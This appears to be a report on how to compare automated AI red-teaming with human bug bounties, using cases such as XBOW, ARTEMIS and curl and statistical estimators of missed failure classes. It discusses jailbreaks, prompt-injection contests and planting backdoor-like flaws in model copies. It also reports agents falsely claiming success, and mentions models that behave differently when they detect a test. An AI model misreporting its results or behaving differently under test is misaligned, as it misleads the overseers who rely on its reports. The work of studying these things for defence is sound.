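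The trial should have more scenarios than most studies so far. With 29 scenarios, a result of 69% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so a difference of two scenarios between a person and a machine could easily be due to chance. With 200 scenarios, the margin falls to about six points. Because both sides attack the same scenarios, the organiser can also compare how many each side broke that the other didn't. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the crowd broke nine that the search missed, and the search broke none that the crowd missed. If each side had been equally likely to win each of those nine, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time.

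Crucible's data leave the effect of automation on people uncertain. To study it, the organiser could randomly assign volunteers to work with or without scripts. This would spread skill and determination evenly between the groups, as long as the organiser counts everyone who gives up.

Even a perfect trial on fixed scenarios leaves out part of what a bounty does. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming can also serve as an existence proof, where one example is enough to show that a failure is possible and no success rate is needed. A separate open round could test how well each side finds such failures by giving both the product and its rules but no list of goals. Reviewers would then count distinct failure classes and rate their severity.

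## Use the record of automated hunters in software bounties

Ordinary software bounties work much like an open round. Hunters choose their own targets and methods, and companies decide which reports describe real flaws. Automated hunters have competed against people in these bounties since at least 2025.

### XBOW's rise to first place

In June 2025 XBOW, an automated penetration tester built by a startup of the same name, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. It attacks systems with their owners' permission to find flaws before criminals do. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it also came first worldwide for the second quarter, and that the company then stopped pursuing the ranking.

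The leaderboard awards points for the number and complexity of resolved flaws, so many small findings can outrank a few serious ones. HackerOne also rates each flaw's impact from 1 to 50. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* gives XBOW a score of about 17, apparently on this scale, and says the score reflects a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, told CyberScoop that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact.

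XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome for most of them:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Of the 886 reports with a verdict, 433 (49%) were new and valid. If the duplicates were also real flaws, the share of reports that found real flaws rises to 72%. XBOW lists 885 severity ratings from the previous 90 days, including 54 critical and 242 high. But only 591 reports were valid or still open, so these ratings must include well over 200 reports that were duplicates or needed no action.

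XBOW searched for flaws on its own, but people helped to interpret the bounties' rules before each search. One programme still removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners. Staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires. The founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that engineers adjust the system when a task takes more than 100 attempts, and that XBOW had earned less than it cost to run. HackerOne has since separated companies from individuals in its rankings.

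A leaderboard ranks hunters individually, so XBOW outscored each of its rivals but not all of them combined. It also had far more targets to choose from than an AI bounty would offer. XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once and picked the most promising from hundreds of thousands. An AI developer's bounty usually covers a few models, so an attacker can't raise its total by finding the same flaw at many companies.

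### Why XBOW relied on fixed checks

Before reporting a flaw, XBOW runs an automatic test, called a validator, to check that the flaw is real. Some validators use a language model, and others are fixed checks. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the planted code runs. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, credits the system's success to fixed checks and warns against trusting a language model's judgement that a flaw exists. De Moor puts XBOW's false-positive rate at 0% to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

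Relying on such checks also limits what a tool can find. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws automated hunters find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm by program. Prins said they miss loopholes in a company's workflow, for example. One such loophole might let a shop's customer claim the same refund twice. Every page works as its programmers intended, so a hunter can recognise the flaw only by understanding how refunds are supposed to work.

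### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the same university network of about 8,000 computers, for similar amounts of time. They paid each professional $2,000 for up to ten hours of work. One of the agents was their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They tested two versions of ARTEMIS and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

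The score combined the severity of each finding with the technical skill it required:

| Entrant | Rank | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 55% |
| OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 57% |
| All ten professionals together | | 49 different flaws | 97% |

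The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals on this score, though it came third in number of valid findings. Another professional also had 13 valid findings and the highest severity total, but finished fourth because most of those flaws were technically simple.

The professionals' pooled total was more than five times the better ARTEMIS result, although they had about ten times as many hours. Most of the 49 flaws had only one or two finders, so each extra person added a good deal. It is unclear whether extra runs of ARTEMIS would have added as much.

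Seven of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS were false, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password, and the login failed. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in because the server returned a code that normally means success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen at once.

ARTEMIS also missed a flaw that let an attacker run programs on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. Eight of the ten people found it. ARTEMIS struggled to use the page's graphical interface, so it looked up known problems with the software, reported some minor ones and moved on. But working from a command line helped it elsewhere. One old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page, and the people gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a command-line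 tool and exploited a flaw that nobody else had found.

Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising where to look. However, they tried each level of hint only once, and the results were erratic. ARTEMIS found one flaw with the most detailed hint, missed it with a vaguer one, and found it again with an even vaguer one.

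The paper's headline cost of $18 an hour is for the version that finished seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 the paper gives for a professional. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout in case it did damage. Both versions used models from 2025, so the ranking is probably out of date.

### How much repeated runs differ

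A single run can misrepresent an automated hunter. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately weak services. A run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three. Erdem also counted how many different sequences of attack phases each model used:

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Different sequences |
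|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

The models failed for different reasons. In 52 runs, Qwen reported that it had finished when it hadn't, and in 23 runs GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps. All 39 of Claude's failures occurred in runs that Anthropic's overloaded servers cut short, so Claude succeeded in every run it completed. A developer that doesn't read its logs could mistake a server fault for a limit on the attacker's ability. Claude also ran with a higher randomness setting than the others, so its 28 sequences aren't comparable with theirs.

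Pooling runs helps even when complete successes are rare. Qwen exploited the three services in 44%, 42% and 79% of its runs. If runs are independent, five runs have a 76% chance of including a complete success, but at least an 87% chance of together exploiting every service at least once.

GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes to the same three flaws, so variety in an attacker's behaviour doesn't imply variety in its findings. Because the server had only three flaws, the study can't show whether repeated runs would keep finding new ones on a real network. HackerOne argues in Infosecurity Magazine that 100 runs of one model produce variations of one kind, while thousands of researchers bring different starting points. HackerOne makes money from those researchers' work and gives no data for this claim, but the spread of the professionals' findings in the ARTEMIS study is consistent with researchers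 bringing different starting points.

### What automation did to the bounties

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, has kept perhaps the fullest public record of how AI changed a bug bounty. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026. More than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, amid many worthless AI-generated reports. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

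The reports then became much better and even more numerous. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all involved AI, and 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have driven away the worst reporters, but better models probably explain most of the increase in real flaws reported. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (Stenberg, *Actual curl rewrites in rust*), almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years.

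This is strong evidence that hunters with AI can find more software flaws than an older, mostly human bounty did. It is weaker evidence about fully automated hunters, because people ran many of these tools and chose what to report. Most of the flaws were also minor.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which looks for flaws in open-source software, shows how much the value of automated reports can vary. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Stenberg's team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner found real problems in 41 cases, but it greatly overstated how many mattered for security. Yet an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find what Stenberg, in *A UAF turned RCE*,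 calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time.

Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *What the bliss taught us*. Since 26 October, the team has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can share the work, so criminals may learn of some flaws before users have a fix.

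Other programmes have changed too:

- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid.
- HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, on 27 March. It explained that AI had increased the discovery of flaws and changed the balance with projects' capacity to fix them.
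- The software project Node.js then lost the money for its own bounty, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.
- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying rewards and now accepts only reports that people have checked by hand, according to heise's *Due to AI*.

Stenberg suspects that money attracted many of the bad reports. That fits what happened at curl, whose reports improved after it stopped paying, and at Google, which was still paying when it closed its programme. But Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid for reports in 2025 and saw no meaningful increase, so money can't be the whole explanation.

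Bounty programmes as a whole are still active. HackerOne reports that researchers earned more than $47 million through its platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. HackerOne now prioritises reports from people with a record of valid findings. Many of those researchers use AI themselves, so a company that compares its automated attacker with today's bounty researchers is partly comparing one set of AI tools with another.

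### What carries over to AI systems

XBOW's method carries over best to attacks that hijack agents. If an attacker makes an assistant cancel a booking or send a file to a stranger, a program can inspect the booking or the outgoing message, much as XBOW's browser checks whether planted code ran. The method is least suited to jailbreaks that extract dangerous knowledge, because someone has to judge how correct, detailed and harmful each answer is. Automation should therefore overtake crowds sooner in agent bounties than in biology bounties.

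In both fields, people have to judge how severe a finding is. Many recent reports to curl describe combinations of options that no real user would choose, which AI found by trying unlikely sequences. Similarly, an attack on an AI system might work only after a conversation that nobody would have. Such an attack may not deserve a reward even if it is repeatable.

Repairs differ more. Stenberg's team traced the serious vulnerability to a pointer, a stored memory address, that curl kept using after it had freed the memory. They could explain the fault, change the code, and test that the original attack no longer worked. The repaired fault is gone from that piece of code, though similar mistakes can remain, and researchers now use AI to search each new curl fix for them.

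Developers can rarely fix a jailbreak by removing a single fault like this, and its cause may survive retraining, as fake reasoning did in GPT-5.6. An automated attacker could therefore keep adding to its total by exploiting the same weakness, so a rising total like curl's 81 would be much weaker evidence of new failure classes in an AI system than of new flaws in software.

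## Estimate how many failures both have missed

The most direct way to learn what an automated attacker misses is to run it alongside a bounty it cannot have learned from. Before the bounty opens, the developer saves the attacker's model weights, instructions, query budget and any catalogue of techniques, and changes none of them afterwards. The automated attacker and the bounty participants then attack the same version of the target under fair-trial rules. When both have finished, reviewers sort all the findings together into failure classes.

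Suppose the crowd found 40 classes of failure and the machine found 60, with 24 in common. The machine found 60% of the crowd's classes (24 of 40) unaided, and the crowd found 40% of the machine's (24 of 60). The first percentage matters most to a company thinking of closing its bounty, because without the crowd the company would have missed the other 16 classes.

"Unaided" has to be interpreted strictly. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about flaws it had missed, it found them. An engineer who reads the bounty's incoming reports and then adjusts the attacker's prompt would be giving the attacker the same kind of hint.

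### How old attacks leak into the machine

Freezing the automated attacker keeps out attacks from the current bounty but not from earlier ones. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had broken a Qwen model but had not worked on any closed model. They also gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. A lab can train an automated attacker on such data deliberately, or by accident, because language models learn from web pages and many web pages describe attacks. A developer who reads contest results and then writes a catalogue of techniques for the attacker also passes them on.

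The machine's prior knowledge of attacks changes what the result means, though it isn't cheating, since the crowd reads the same web pages. Reviewers should mark which of the crowd's classes were public or in the developer's data before the freeze. Suppose 28 of the 40 were, and the machine found 22 of those but only two of the 12 new ones. Its overall rate of 60% would then combine 79% of the old classes with 17% of the new ones. Such a machine could take over the crowd's routine work but would be a poor substitute for the people who invent attacks.

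### Plant flaws to get a known total

The two percentages don't measure how many classes of failure both sides missed. An organiser can estimate that by planting flaws, because it knows how many it planted. For example, a developer could train a copy of the target to obey any text laid out like a delivery receipt, or remove a filter's rules for one language, then check which side, if either, finds the flaw.

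DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted vulnerabilities in open-source software for its AI Cyber Challenge. Aggarwal and Singh report in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that the best automated systems found 37% of them in the 2024 semifinals and 86% a year later. The winning systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed. The 86% may overstate the share of real flaws the systems find, because an organiser can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of.

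### Estimate the total from the overlap

Biologists have a similar problem when they count frogs in a pond. In a method called capture-recapture, they catch some frogs, mark them and let them go, then catch more and see how many have marks. If few do, the pond must hold many frogs. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, used the method to think about undiscovered software vulnerabilities. For failure classes, let n1 be the number the crowd finds, n2 the number the machine finds, and m the number both find. The estimated total is:

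N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, the estimated total is 41 × 61 / 25 − 1, or about 99 classes. The crowd's coverage is about 40% and the machine's about 61%. Together they found 76 classes, or 77%, and missed about 23.

The crowd found 40% of the machine's classes. If the machine's classes are a fair sample of all the classes, the crowd's 40 classes are also about 40% of the total, which is then about 100. The formula gives 99 because the 1s added in it correct a tendency to overestimate. This correction matters more when the overlap is small. In Geer's example, biologists mark 41 frogs, later catch 62, and find marks on six. The simple calculation gives 424 frogs and the corrected one gives 377.

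Chance alone makes the estimate of 99 quite uncertain. The usual formula for its error gives a 95% range of about 81 to 117, so the crowd and the machine together might have missed between 5 and 41 classes. Even this range depends on several strong assumptions that Geer lists, including that every frog is equally likely to be caught and that the population does not change between catches. Freezing the target satisfies the second assumption, but the first fails because some failure classes are much easier to find than others.

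To see the effect, suppose there are really 40 easy classes and 100 hard ones:

| Classes | Exist | Crowd finds | Machine finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 140 | 40 | 60 | 24 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the estimate is still 99, but the true total is 140 classes, which is outside the 95% range. The crowd and the machine have found 54% of the classes, not the 77% that the estimate implies. The estimate is too low because most of the overlap comes from easy classes, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

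Applying the formula separately to the easy and hard rows gives 40 and 87, which add up to a better estimate of 127. In practice nobody knows in advance which classes are hard, but an organiser could make separate estimates for text, images and long conversations.

Planted flaws offer another check. Suppose there are 20, of which the machine finds 15 and the crowd 12. If the two searches were independent, both would find about nine of the same flaws. If they share 11, the searches tend to find the same flaws, and the formula gives a total of about 16 instead of the true 20. The estimate for real classes is then probably too low as well.

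Other errors make the estimate too high. People and machines may look in different places, for example if the crowd mostly uses images and the machine mostly uses text, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimated total. Reviewers' mistakes also inflate it. If they overlook six of the 24 matches because the machine words its attacks differently, the estimate rises from 99 to 131. If ten of the machine's 60 classes are false successes, the estimate should have been about 83 rather than 99.

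Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains the method with an imaginary product that two groups search for bugs. One group is the company's own engineers, so the example is close to comparing a developer's in-house automated red-teaming with outside bug-bounty hunters. Nobody ever fixes a bug in the example, just as nobody fixes one in a frozen target.

A related method, removal-capture, can work with a single searcher. It hunts once, removes everything it found, and hunts again with equal effort:

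N ≈ n1² / (n1 − n2)

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers found in each hunt. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne, imagine human testers who find 80 vulnerabilities and then 60, which gives an estimated total of 320, and an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, which gives 8,000. They suggest that software has always contained far more flaws than people could find. That may be true, but their figures are hypothetical and the formula is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the AI system's second hunt had found 760, the estimate would double to 16,000. The method also works poorly for jailbreaks, because a developer can rarely remove a whole class of failures between hunts.

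### Estimate the total from rare classes

One can also estimate what a search missed from its own findings. If many of its classes have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to measure this while breaking German naval ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If a search has n findings, and f1 classes have exactly one finding each, the Good-Turing estimate is:

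chance that the next finding is of a new class ≈ f1 / n

The reason is that any of the n findings could have arrived last, and it would have been new only if no other finding belonged to its class. That is true of f1 of them.

Anne Chao's estimator, Chao1, gives a total number of classes. S is the number found so far, and f2 is the number with exactly two findings:

total classes ≈ S + f1² / (2 × f2)

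Suppose a search has 500 findings in 60 classes, with 20 classes found once and ten found twice. The chance that the next finding is of a new class is 20/500, or 4%, and the estimated total is 60 + 20²/(2 × 10), or 80 classes. The search has therefore missed about a quarter of the classes, even though 96% of further findings would be repeats. The 20 missing classes share the remaining 4%, so each would turn up about once in 500 findings on average. A developer who saw only that nearly all new reports were duplicates could easily think the search was finished.

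The estimators depend on those duplicates. If a bounty kept only the first report of each class, it would have 60 classes with one finding each and none with two. Chao1's alternative formula for this case, S + f1(f1 − 1)/2, would then estimate 1,830 classes.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "Software Testing as Species Discovery", brought these estimators to software testing. Ecologists catch insects in a rainforest and use the sample to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on millions of generated inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and each behaviour of the software is like a species.

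Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The Chao1 estimate of its coverage was 78%, so it was worth continuing. After 24 hours the estimate was 98%, and Böhme suggested this was probably a good time to stop.

Such estimates can change a lot during a run. The estimated total was about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate. That estimate was still close enough to be useful, because AFL found only about 300 more paths in the remaining six days.

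Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) also gives a formula for how many new species (here, failure classes) further testing will find. In the example with 60 classes, it predicts about 13 new ones in the next 500 findings and 17 in the next 1,000. Böhme warns that such guarantees cover only failures the checking program can recognise. For AI systems, the estimated total likewise leaves out every class the judge would reject.

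### How the estimators did in tests

Fuzzing is a good way to test these estimators because researchers can run a fuzzer for a long time and check the predictions. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. For 31 of the programs, they saw no sign that the fuzzers were approaching a limit. They then tested seven estimators. On programs whose true limit they didn't know, all seven predicted maximums that the fuzzer later exceeded.

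Chao's estimators are meant to give a lower bound. In the example, the next finding has a 4% chance of belonging to a new class, but that 4% could be divided among 20 classes or 2,000 much rarer ones, and the findings so far cannot rule out the larger number. The figure of 80 classes therefore means "probably at least 80".

Some of the same researchers planned a stricter test of 12 estimators in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025). They would try the estimators on artificial programs built so that the true total is known, and check whether that total fell within each estimate's 90% confidence interval. They also planned to use 32 real programs and change the length of time that counts as one sample, for example from 15 minutes to an hour. The length is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give much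 the same answer either way. The paper contains no results because it is a registered report, which sets out a method before the experiment.

*Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same university, describes existing estimators as sometimes inaccurate and unstable, and often too high. The researchers used seven programs to test six statistical models of how a fuzzer discovers code. The model that fitted the data best gave estimates no more accurate than those from the older methods.

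The 2023 study found the estimates too low and this one found them often too high, so a developer cannot just add a safety margin in one direction. Estimates for AI failures will probably be even less accurate. A fuzzer can generate millions of inputs, and a program can identify each path exactly, whereas a bounty may have a few hundred findings in classes that reviewers disagree about.

### Why a learning attacker misleads the estimators

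The Good-Turing and Chao1 estimators treat findings as random draws from a population in which the chance of drawing each class of failure stays the same, but an attacker that learns changes those chances every time it updates.

Suppose the machine with 500 findings rewords the attacks from 15 of the 20 classes it has found only once, five times each, and every rewording succeeds. It now has 575 findings in the same 60 classes. Only five classes still have a single finding, so the Good-Turing chance falls from 4% to 0.9% and Chao1 falls from 80 classes to 61. The search looks almost complete, although all the extra effort went into classes the machine had already found. An attacker with a bonus for novelty can make the search look less complete than it is, because avoiding repeats keeps the number of single findings high.

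Fuzzers that learn from feedback have the same problem. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimators substantially understate the chance that these fuzzers will discover something new. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed new estimators that account for learning, but those estimators would need fresh tests on attackers built from language models.

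Learning can also produce sudden jumps. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's runs, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%. A jailbreak search could jump similarly if the attacker discovered that a target accepts forged system messages, which would make dozens of other attacks possible.

The simplest remedy is to count whole runs instead of findings. The developer starts the frozen machine many times, with different random seeds and no shared memory. f1 is then the number of classes that exactly one run found, and f2 the number that exactly two runs found. Learning within a run is not a problem, because each run counts as a single draw. But 20 runs provide much less data than 500 findings, so the estimate will be rough.

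In a crowd, each participant can count as one draw. Most of the flaws that professionals found in the ARTEMIS study were found by only one or two of them, which suggests that many more remained. But participants differ widely in skill and effort, and they share tricks, so they are not very like random draws either.

Another check is to compare estimates with learning on and off. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to run the same fuzzer with and without feedback. Both versions can eventually reach the same code, so their estimates of the total reachable code should agree once learning no longer distorts them. This works less well for jailbreaks, because an attacker that can't learn may never produce some attacks.

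The same plan tests a proposed rule that estimates become reliable once f1 has fallen to the level of f2. In the example, f1 was 20 and f2 was 10, so under this rule testing would continue. After the machine reworded its old attacks, f1 was 5 and f2 was still 10, so the estimate would count as reliable even though it had become worse. A developer could instead use half of the runs to predict how many new classes the other half will find, then check the prediction.

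### What the Arena's straight lines mean

For every model in the Arena, successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from this that even the stronger models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. The steady rise does show that participants had not run out of working attacks. But the graph plots successful attacks, not failure classes, so participants may have stopped finding new classes long before the end.

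For example, people made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded roughly 1,670 times, an average of about 45 successes for each of its 37 scenarios. They broke all 37, so the number of broken scenarios must have stopped rising at some point while the number of successes kept rising.

Reusing one template is enough to produce a straight line. If a template works on 5% of attempts, 10,000 attempts produce about 500 successes, and the next 10,000 produce about 500 more. A new template can bend the line upwards. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 steepen sharply at about the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. Most of the successes after such a bend may come from a single class.

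A discovery curve would answer the question better, because it plots the number of classes found against effort. An invented contest might look like this:

| Attempts | Successful attacks | Failure classes found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 31 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 42 |
| 30,000 | 900 | 47 |
| 40,000 | 1,200 | 49 |

The number of successes does not show the search slowing down, but the last 10,000 attempts added only two classes. An organiser could draw the curve from a real contest by putting the participants in many random orders and averaging the number of classes found by the first participant, the first two, and so on. This keeps the curve from depending on who joined first.

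The Arena's 27 strategies are too broad for this purpose. People probably tried nearly all of them early on, so the curve would flatten quickly even if many distinct attacks remained undiscovered. A flat curve also applies only to the people and methods that produced it, so one from a contest that banned images could not be used to estimate how many image attacks were missed.

### What it means to find nothing

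If a search of n random, independent attempts finds no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At a rate of 3/n, such a search would find no failures only about 5% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound to safety benchmarks. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 299 random prompts if the model fails on 1% of prompts, and 29,956 if it fails on 0.01%. Kaur therefore considers current benchmarks adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

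Even 520 prompts may tell us less than they seem to. If they consist of rewordings of a few templates, the model tends to pass or fail each group together. Kaur gives a standard correction:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

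The bound is even less informative about a determined attacker, who can make hundreds of attempts and would probably succeed at least once even if only 0.57% of attempts worked. Attackers also look for unusual prompts that a random sample would almost never include, and no number of clean results on ordinary prompts can limit how often those unusual prompts work.

An attacker's own attempts don't fit the 3/n rule either. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. The rule can fail badly if one ignores this, as Anthropic's classifier bounty shows. The crowd made 569,000 attempts on the third version of the defence and produced no universal jailbreak. If each attempt counted as a separate trial, the rule would put the success rate below about one in 190,000, yet outside experts did find universal jailbreaks.

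A failed campaign can be good evidence that a model is safe if the attacker breaks unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Kaur uses made-up rates to show that a high attack success rate is not enough. If an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure on a new model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptably safe models, even five independent failed campaigns multiply those odds by less than eight.

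To measure the 90%, a developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the weakness, such as a copy of the target with a planted flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers break them. Results from the control would overstate the attacker's ability if the real target behaves more carefully when it detects a test.

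Near misses can also inform the estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast the risk across many more queries. A developer could see the risk rising before any test fails. The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary users but doubtful for attackers.

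### Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI bounty

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many failure classes an AI bounty or contest missed. Some automated red-teaming papers report "coverage", but this measures something else. Wei and colleagues, for example, count how many of six preset threat categories their attacker triggered at least once. An attacker could score six out of six and still miss most of the failure classes in each category.

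Researchers have used these estimators on other problems in AI. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good-Turing to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but has not yet produced. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses another version to estimate how often a deployed system will meet conditions that its data barely covers. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to gaps in the logs of AI agents, using synthetic data. It also cites VSAT, a tool that estimates the completeness of a language model's security audit of a web application. VSAT may be the closest precedent, though it looks for software flaws rather than failures of the model itself.

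Gray Swan could probably make a first estimate for the Arena from data it already has, because it kept repeated successes by different people and knows who made each attempt. Reviewers would need to sort the 8,648 successful attacks into classes narrower than the 27 strategies, then count how many participants found each class. An ordinary bounty could do the same if it recorded the class and finder of every duplicate before closing the report.

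## Weigh the costs and divide the work between machines and people

Looking for the failures that both sides missed takes more searching, and a developer has to decide whether to spend its money on people or on machines. Published figures rarely cover the whole bill:

| Cost | Crowd | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Rules, scenarios, recruitment | Training or buying the attacker, building test environments |
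| Searching | Prizes, platform fees, computing for the target, unpaid hours | Computing for the attacker and the target |
| Checking | Reading reports, removing duplicates, hearing appeals | Running the judges, reading samples |
| Upkeep | Keeping good participants interested | Staff to repair, update and guard the attacker |

The prizes are often the only publicly reported cost of a bug-bounty programme. For example, Anthropic thanks HackerOne for supporting its first classifier bounty but doesn't say what the platform charged.

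### Why crowds look cheap

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or $4.63 per success. That figure leaves out the staff who wrote the 41 scenarios, computing power, checking and the entrants' unpaid time. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the pilot wave from the count of successes, although the prize pool apparently covered the whole contest.

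Two of the missing costs can be estimated roughly. If each of the 271,588 attempts used ten cents of computing, running the models cost about $27,000. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spent two minutes on each success, checking cost another $17,000. Adding these brings the total to nearly $10 per success, excluding Gray Swan's salaries.

The choice of what to count matters far more. Judging by the contest's benchmark, people broke about 380 combinations of model and scenario, at $105 in prizes each. The 27 broad strategies cost about $1,500 each. A machine that produced successes for $2 each would look like a bargain next to the $4.63 per success, but not if they were all rewordings of one trick.

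Anthropic's public demo looks cheap at about $15 an hour, which is the $55,000 Anthropic paid out divided by an estimated 3,700 hours. That figure is only an average, because four entrants shared the money and everyone else worked for nothing, some of them before Anthropic had offered any prize. Anthropic had announced only $30,000 and added the rest afterwards. Without the addition, the average would have been about $8 an hour. The earlier classifier bounty paid about $20 an hour, or anywhere from $13 to $29 given the uncertainty about hours.

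Professionals cost much more. Those who competed with ARTEMIS received at least $200 an hour, and at that rate the demo's 3,700 hours would have cost $740,000. The participants in effect donated most of the difference, out of curiosity or in the hope of winning, and a company can't count on that for every release.

The $15 also leaves out the cost of running and grading more than 300,000 chats. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% of those on one question. Anthropic corrected for this and regraded the submissions of two people who had fallen one question short.

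### What machines cost

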